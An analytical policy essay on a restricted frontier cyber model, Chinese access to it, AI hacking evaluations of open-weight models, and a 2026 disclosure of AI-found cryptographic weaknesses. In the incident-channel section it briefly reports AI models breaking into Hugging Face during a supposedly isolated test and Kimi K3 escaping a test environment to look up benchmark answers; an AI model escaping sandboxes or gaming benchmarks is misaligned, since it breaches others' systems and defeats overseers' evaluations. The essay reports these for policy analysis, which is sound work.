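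By August there was clearer evidence of what the Chinese government thought. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* recounts a Bloomberg report that officials in Beijing saw models such as Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access "for normal purposes". Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but the fear was reasonable because the NSA was already testing Mythos for espionage.

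Chinese officials were also drafting possible responses in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. They considered sanctions and adding American AI companies to a list of restricted businesses. Neither would have hurt Anthropic much, since it does no business in China.

Chinese officials partly undermine their complaint by describing the model as an offensive weapon, because this gives its owner a reason to keep it from them, even if they want it for defence.

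### Reasons to help a rival defend itself

Chinese organisations run much of the same software as everyone else, so a flaw in Linux endangers them too. In 2017, WannaCry hit Chinese universities and interrupted electronic payments at PetroChina's petrol stations. But Chinese users can already install patches for shared software, so access to Mythos would help most with software used only in China.

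Weak security in China can also harm people elsewhere. In October 2016, attackers used hijacked cameras and video recorders to overwhelm a company that directs internet traffic, and many Americans couldn't reach Twitter or Netflix for hours. Many of the devices contained parts from the Chinese manufacturer Hangzhou Xiongmai. Its customers abroad would have benefited from better testing in China. However, the attackers got in with default passwords, which testers can find without a frontier model.

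The security dilemma is another reason. A government that believes a rival can break into its power grid at will may plant its own hackers in the rival's networks so it can hit back. In February 2024, US agencies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had positioned themselves this way in American infrastructure, in some cases keeping their access for at least five years. Those preparations began long before Mythos existed. Giving China the model might have removed one motive for further preparations, but not the others.

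Some opponents of restricted access worry more about the concentration of power than about China. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* opposes responding to Mythos with ever-tighter limits on who can use advanced AI. That argument applies more easily to small companies and allied governments than to China, whose spies have already misused an American model.

### What Chinese intelligence could gain

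Chinese state hackers probably have the most to gain from access. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 relied on unsophisticated, largely open-source tools. The campaign was new in how the group coordinated the work and how much of it the AI did. A stronger model could have helped the same group break into more of its roughly 30 targets.

Even an honest Chinese user could end up helping the intelligence services. A software company that used Mythos to find a flaw in its own product would have to report it to the government within 48 hours. If the flaw were in an open-source component, Chinese agencies could learn how to attack foreign users before a patch existed. Microsoft stopped giving Chinese security firms demonstration code because of this kind of reporting law.

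Access would also reveal what the model can't do. An intelligence agency could run Mythos on programs in which it already knew of secret flaws, see which ones the model found and save the others for later attacks. Even if Anthropic blocked every request for an exploit, the agency would learn which of those flaws American defenders were likely to fix. Forgers similarly test their fakes against deepfake detectors.

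Another danger is distillation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accused the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models of training on Claude's answers. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model.

Kimi K3 is much better at general programming than at writing exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A model trained on the answers of a public American model would see few exploits, because safeguards block many requests for them. If that is what happened, access to Mythos with fewer safeguards would have supplied the missing examples.

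According to techyes' *China white house anthropic mythos*, Semafor reported in June that the White House had imposed its export order partly because it feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The White House did not confirm this.

### Choices between full access and none

The simplest alternative is to send China fixes without giving it access to Mythos. This already happens with open-source software, since anyone can install the patches that follow from Anthropic's reports. Fixing software made by Chinese companies is harder, because a company has to learn about a flaw to fix it, and the 48-hour rule then requires it to tell the government. Anthropic could shorten the time between report and fix by sending a tested patch with the report. The government would still learn of the flaw, but the company could start protecting customers the same day.

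Engineers from both countries could also repair shared open-source software together. Many already do. Huawei employees, for example, regularly contribute to the Linux kernel. American participants could run the flaw-finding model while everyone reviewed the repairs. The main risk is sabotage by a trusted contributor. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had worked on the project for more than two years, earning its maintainer's trust, before planting the backdoor. Public code gives outsiders a chance to catch sabotage, but the engineer found this backdoor only because he was investigating why logins had become slightly slower.

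Governments could warn each other about incidents without sharing code or models. For example, one could report that criminals were exploiting a flaw in hospital equipment, or that an AI system had escaped from a test. A warning sent after an attack has begun reveals little to the attackers, but it may expose how the sender detected them.

Limits on targets would address the fear of attack more directly. The two countries could agree not to attack hospitals or the systems that control nuclear weapons. They made a related promise in 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins around that time, but the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Limits on sabotage would be even harder to check, because an intruder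 can use the same access to a network for spying or sabotage, and which one is intended may not be clear until the sabotage begins.

None of these measures would let Chinese organisations search their own private code with Mythos. Anthropic's scanning service could search it for them without letting them direct the model, but a Chinese bank or ministry would have to show its code to an American company. Few would agree, and those that did would still receive a list of flaws that the Chinese state might demand to see.

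### Which safety research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to judge joint research with a rival. They examine technical AI safety, which is broader than cybersecurity, and list four risks:

1. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. Some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful.
2. It could help the rival catch up or move ahead.
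3. It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology.
4. It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by misusing shared computers.

They apply these risks to four areas of research, and judge the first two below to be easier for rivals than the others:

| Area | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's equipment and security, or a partner could plant a backdoor that let it fake compliance |
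| Protocols and good practice | Agreeing on how to report an AI incident | States may promote standards that favour their own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Building a computing centre for safety research | Researchers could use the same computers to build dangerous systems |
| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack | The tests may reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

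Verification is easier because it can confirm a claim without revealing much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty. Under the treaty, countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory using sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see.

The risks also vary within each area. Testing a model for biased answers exposes few secrets, but testing its hacking skills may require methods for drawing out its full ability, and a rival could use those methods to improve its own models. General testing software is much safer to share. Government institutes in an international network used British and Singaporean software of this kind in a joint trial.

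Giving China access to Mythos would fail this test because it could help Chinese developers catch up, reveal which flaws American defenders can find, and give Chinese spies a powerful tool. A shared procedure for reporting incidents would avoid most of these problems.

But Bucknall and colleagues rate only the risk of each area and leave the specific benefits to later research. An activity can be safe because it achieves little. For example, standards that record what both countries already know can't make a Chinese hospital's computers much safer unless the hospital follows them. Sharing patches carries more risk than agreeing on definitions, but it protects more people.

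### What the refusal bought

Anthropic's refusal gave defenders time, but less than the company might have hoped, because Chinese developers were already building strong models and publishing their weights. In June, the Beijing company 360 Security launched a model that it presented as an alternative to Mythos (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*).

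Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Before then, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested K3's hacking skills. In one test, ExploitBench, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In another, they had to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines the results from UK AISI / CAISI (2026) with the American average on ExploitBench from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the strongest open-weight model in June.

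| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best American models. A one-in-ten success rate is still dangerous if the attacker loses little by failing. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

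The comparison has several limits. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would get less help from those models than the testers did. They ran only a few tests on Kimi K3, and its overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

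Other measurements put the Chinese models several months behind. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A full attempt at the network attack was also cheaper with a Chinese model, at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, but that figure covers all its abilities, not just hacking.

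Moonshot announced a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. On the company's own test of exploiting real flaws, a version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3 (Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts removed only a small part of the improvement. The more capable version also shows that Chinese developers can have stronger models than the ones they release openly, and perhaps their government could obtain them.

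In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Kimi the first open-weight model to reach that level. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one network, which had antivirus software on every machine, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, where the attack started outside the network, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance.

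Each successful run cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker who succeeds once in ten tries would spend about $420 per break-in. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks. Neither model could break into the third network, which had no known weaknesses, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did so in every run they completed. AISI did not test how well the models write exploits, and the simulated networks again had no active defenders. So Kimi may still be worse than Mythos 5 at finding new flaws, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

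Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights was 4 November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That timing was roughly in line with Anthropic's June forecast for rival models. On attacks against networks, Moonshot took about four and a half months to match a model Anthropic released that June.

Refusal still had some value because it kept Mythos from China's intelligence services while American companies and their partners searched for flaws, and American developers have since moved further ahead. But by early November, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. If similar models tend to find the same flaws, people using Kimi may find many of the unpatched ones. Defenders would have gained more from those seven months if they had installed more patches.

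The refusal also can't have protected Chinese organisations, which now have an open-weight model they can run on their own computers without asking an American company. Both they and criminals can use it to look for flaws in private code.

### A channel for AI incidents

At their September 2026 summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a more modest form of cooperation, a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel lets governments warn each other, but it doesn't give either side access to the other's models, put any targets off limits or fix insecure software.

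The two governments had some experience to build on. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An incident channel requires a more detailed agreement than a statement of principle does. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the parties have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be and who should receive which information.

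Accidents are the easiest cases. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI thought was isolated. In August, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. If the OpenAI models had entered a Chinese government network, or Kimi K3 an American one, officials could have mistaken the accident for a deliberate attack. A prompt explanation might have prevented retaliation, but officials would have needed evidence to believe it.

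Governments are much less likely to report their own espionage. A communication channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro has made attacks harder to attribute, because anyone in any country can run it. Investigators who find traces of a Chinese model after a break-in can't conclude that the Chinese government was responsible.

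## The weaknesses in internet cryptography disclosed in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The warning and advice on what to use instead were public, but very few people learned what the weaknesses are. Anthropic could keep Mythos out of China by refusing to open an account, but a mathematical discovery is harder to withhold because others may work it out independently.

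### What public-key cryptography protects

When someone opens a bank's website, their browser and the bank's computer have to agree on a secret key over a network that strangers can read. *Public-key cryptography* makes this possible. The padlock symbol in a browser shows that the two computers are setting up such a connection, as Ben-Sasson (2026) explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*

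One common method of agreeing on a shared key can be shown with small numbers. Both sides openly agree on 5 and 23. The browser picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The bank does the same with its own secret number, 15, and sends 19. Each side then raises the number it received to its own secret power, divides by 23 again and gets a remainder of 2, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper who has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19 must work out one of the secret powers. That is easy here, but nobody has known how to do it with numbers hundreds of digits long.

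*Elliptic-curve* cryptography uses a similar puzzle about points on a curve, which allows much shorter keys. RSA, an older method, relies on how hard it is to split a huge number into its two prime factors. Nobody has proved that any of these puzzles is hard. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned in September that AI might find a way to solve them.

Digital signatures rely on the same mathematics. They show that a bank's website really belongs to the bank or that an update comes from the software's maker. Someone who could forge them could disguise malicious software as a security patch.

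Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could solve all these puzzles. *Post-quantum* cryptography runs on ordinary phones and computers but should resist such a machine. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

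### Why nobody can simply patch it

In 2014, researchers found that the encryption library OpenSSL could leak secrets from a server's memory. The mathematics was sound, but a programmer had left out a check, and the library's maintainers fixed the flaw by adding it. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every program that uses the method, however well written. No single software maker can fix it. A bank, for example, can't switch methods alone, because its customers' devices must support the new one too.

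The NSA advises organisations to list the public-key methods they use and decide what to do about equipment they can't update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Bitcoin is an extreme case because no company runs it and owners have to move their own coins. Hours after the American warning, someone moved 50 bitcoins from each of four wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

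These changes take years even when the details are public. In 2004, Chinese researchers published an attack on MD5, a method of computing hashes that many digital signatures relied on. Eight years later, parts of Microsoft's systems still accepted MD5, and the spy program Flame used a forged signature to pass as a Windows update.

Changing methods also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later.

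### Who learned what

In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

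The US government had spoken first, on 2 December. The NSA told operators of systems that hold classified information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some methods in use. The same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice to migrate.

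The timing caused confusion because on 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards the NSA was recommending. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical, and the companies later said it was unrelated to the secret findings. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe the 5 December statement as part of a coordinated effort to calm people after a week of mixed messages, during which bitcoin plunged.

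Britain confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called it "new" and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

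The date of the British briefing is not public. It is also not publicly known whether Washington told any other government before 2 December, including those in the rest of the Five Eyes, the EU or NATO, or how any government it told reacted in private.

| Recipient | What it received, as far as the public knows |
|---|---|
| US government | Reports of the weaknesses from both companies |
| Britain's NCSC | A classified briefing from its US partner |
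| Cloudflare | A briefing that its chief executive says he can't fully describe |
| Everyone else | A warning, the advice to migrate and an assurance that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected |

Anthropic has held off AI-powered cryptography research since October at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. If the NSA made that request because of Anthropic's findings, the US government knew of them at least a month before the public warning.

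### Judging the danger from outside

Outsiders could learn something about the weaknesses from the recommended remedy. On the day of the NSA's advisory, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, compared the algorithms it flagged with the agency's usual recommendations. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought, while RSA and a larger curve might work as a stopgap. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the NSA had mentioned no advance in quantum computing.

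Others were less sure. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite listed a better quantum attack and better quantum error correction as other possible explanations. He said that no public information made any of them more likely.

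Even the name of the algorithm would not reveal the danger. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, stresses the difference between a result that astonishes cryptographers and one that lets someone read real traffic. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose an attacker's computers can do a billion billion steps a second:

| Steps the attack needs | Time to find one key |
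|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸, the best public attack | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | About two weeks |

Cryptographers might call the curve broken in either of the last two cases, but only the last would let a government read its rivals' messages.

A rule associated with the Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca shows why this matters. Let X be how many years data must stay secret, Y how many years migration will take, and Z how many years remain before an attacker can break the old method. Some data will be exposed if:

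X + Y > Z

Suppose a foreign ministry's cables must stay secret for ten years and migration takes four. The last cable sent by the old method must stay safe until year 14. If attacks become practical in 20 years, the ministry can migrate at a normal pace. If they become practical in five, the cables it sends today are already at risk, and every month of delay puts more cables at risk. The ministry can estimate how long its cables must stay secret and how long migration will take, but the best evidence about when attacks will become practical is secret.

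It could try to infer Z from the behaviour of those who know more, but they have reacted differently from one another. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its target of moving the most important systems by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse insisted that the date was not optional. The difference may only reflect that companies can move faster than a whole country.

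China and Russia have their own cryptographic standards and cannot tell from the warning whether these are affected. China's SM2 uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, and Russia's signature standard allows curves of that size. If Valsorda is right and the weakness affects all such curves, both standards need replacing, but they may be safe if it depends on a special feature of the American curves.

Acting on too little information is also risky, because a rushed change can bring down the systems it is supposed to protect. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears a worldwide upgrade on the scale of the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing.

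### What informed governments might gain

The NSA protects American secrets and also breaks other countries' codes. Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ, which also does both. Whitehouse expected any exploitation of the discovery to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals. That should reassure bank customers, but foreign ministries still have reason to worry, because the agencies most likely to have the necessary computers include the two that know about the weakness.

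There is no public evidence that either agency is exploiting the weakness, and one that mainly wanted to do so would have had good reason to stay silent, because every system that migrates becomes harder to read. But the warning came too late to protect traffic that spies had already recorded. If the attack is or becomes practical, informed governments could have a lasting advantage over others even if every country migrates promptly.

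The NSA may want the same advantage in future. Its proposed rules for AI companies include a "first look" at significant code-breaking findings and security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to The Jerusalem Post's sources. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements. A first look would create the same conflict of interest as the agency's stock of undisclosed software flaws. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, so requiring them would also shut out most foreign cryptographers, including those from allied countries.

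### Whether to tell cryptographers more

The companies have a good reason to withhold their methods. Publishing an attack helps defenders most when they need the details to build a fix, and here the fix already exists. A hospital can adopt ML-KEM without knowing what is wrong with its old encryption, but an attacker would learn a great deal from the method. The companies also argue that testing models before release gives defenders time to act.

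They support that argument by citing Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her point doesn't depend on that, because American rules do not bind a laboratory in Beijing, and the research that finds weaknesses in old methods also tests their replacements.

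Goldwasser's argument concerns research, and she accepts caution about publishing attacks on systems in use. Her argument therefore supports the companies' decision to look for weaknesses more than it supports the pauses. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Reuters' sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to decide "who sees what when". A pause reduces the number of people who might leak an attack, but it could delay the discovery of a flaw in the new standards.

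That risk is the best argument for telling independent cryptographers more. Governments and businesses everywhere are moving to ML-KEM and ML-DSA on the assurance that these don't share the secret weakness. Outsiders have reason to check this but can't. After its lattice research, Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" in the long-term mathematical security of both standards. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them, but Soghoian points out that it seemed to be referring to the published research, not the secret findings. Foreign governments also remember that in 2014 NIST withdrew support for a random number generator promoted by the NSA, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a backdoor in it.

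Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak. As he understands it, those already briefed are sworn to secrecy. He also wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government. Cryptographers already have a suitable group of reviewers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which they formed in November to assess results found by AI. It has judged Anthropic's lattice papers interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Reviewers from several countries could examine the secret method under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether the new standards are safe from it.

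The companies could also publish which algorithms are affected and roughly how many steps an attack needs. That would give other governments a much better basis for estimating Z. It would encourage attackers too, but they already know there is something to find, and Valsorda has told them where he would look. Publishing these details without the method therefore seems worth the small extra risk, unless the attack needs so few steps that revealing the number would start a race to find it.

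### How long the secret could last

Intelligence agencies have kept mathematical discoveries secret before. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, invented the encryption method now called RSA. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but three academics in Massachusetts published the same idea in 1977. In the mid-1970s, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept quiet about it at the NSA's request. That secret lasted longer, as outsiders did not publish the method until about 1990.

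Weaknesses like these probably won't stay secret for long now. Two companies found some within months of each other, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. If they did, a third developer with a similar model could well find them too, and if they found different ones, there may be more to find. Either way, rivals have learned from the announcement that the search is worth their computing time.

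If Chinese developers trail American ones in mathematics by about as much as they recently have in hacking, one of them could find the same weaknesses by around the middle of 2027. This estimate is rough because the American models are unreleased and a mathematical discovery depends partly on luck. If an attack needed an enormous computer, most of those who learned of it would still be unable to carry it out.

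Migration will take much longer. Google aims to finish its own by 2029, and an American executive order has moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. People who use large online services will be protected sooner, often without noticing. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption and that automatic updates will extend it. Organisations with old equipment and little money will be exposed longest in any country, and few of them are likely to receive a classified briefing on how much time they have.
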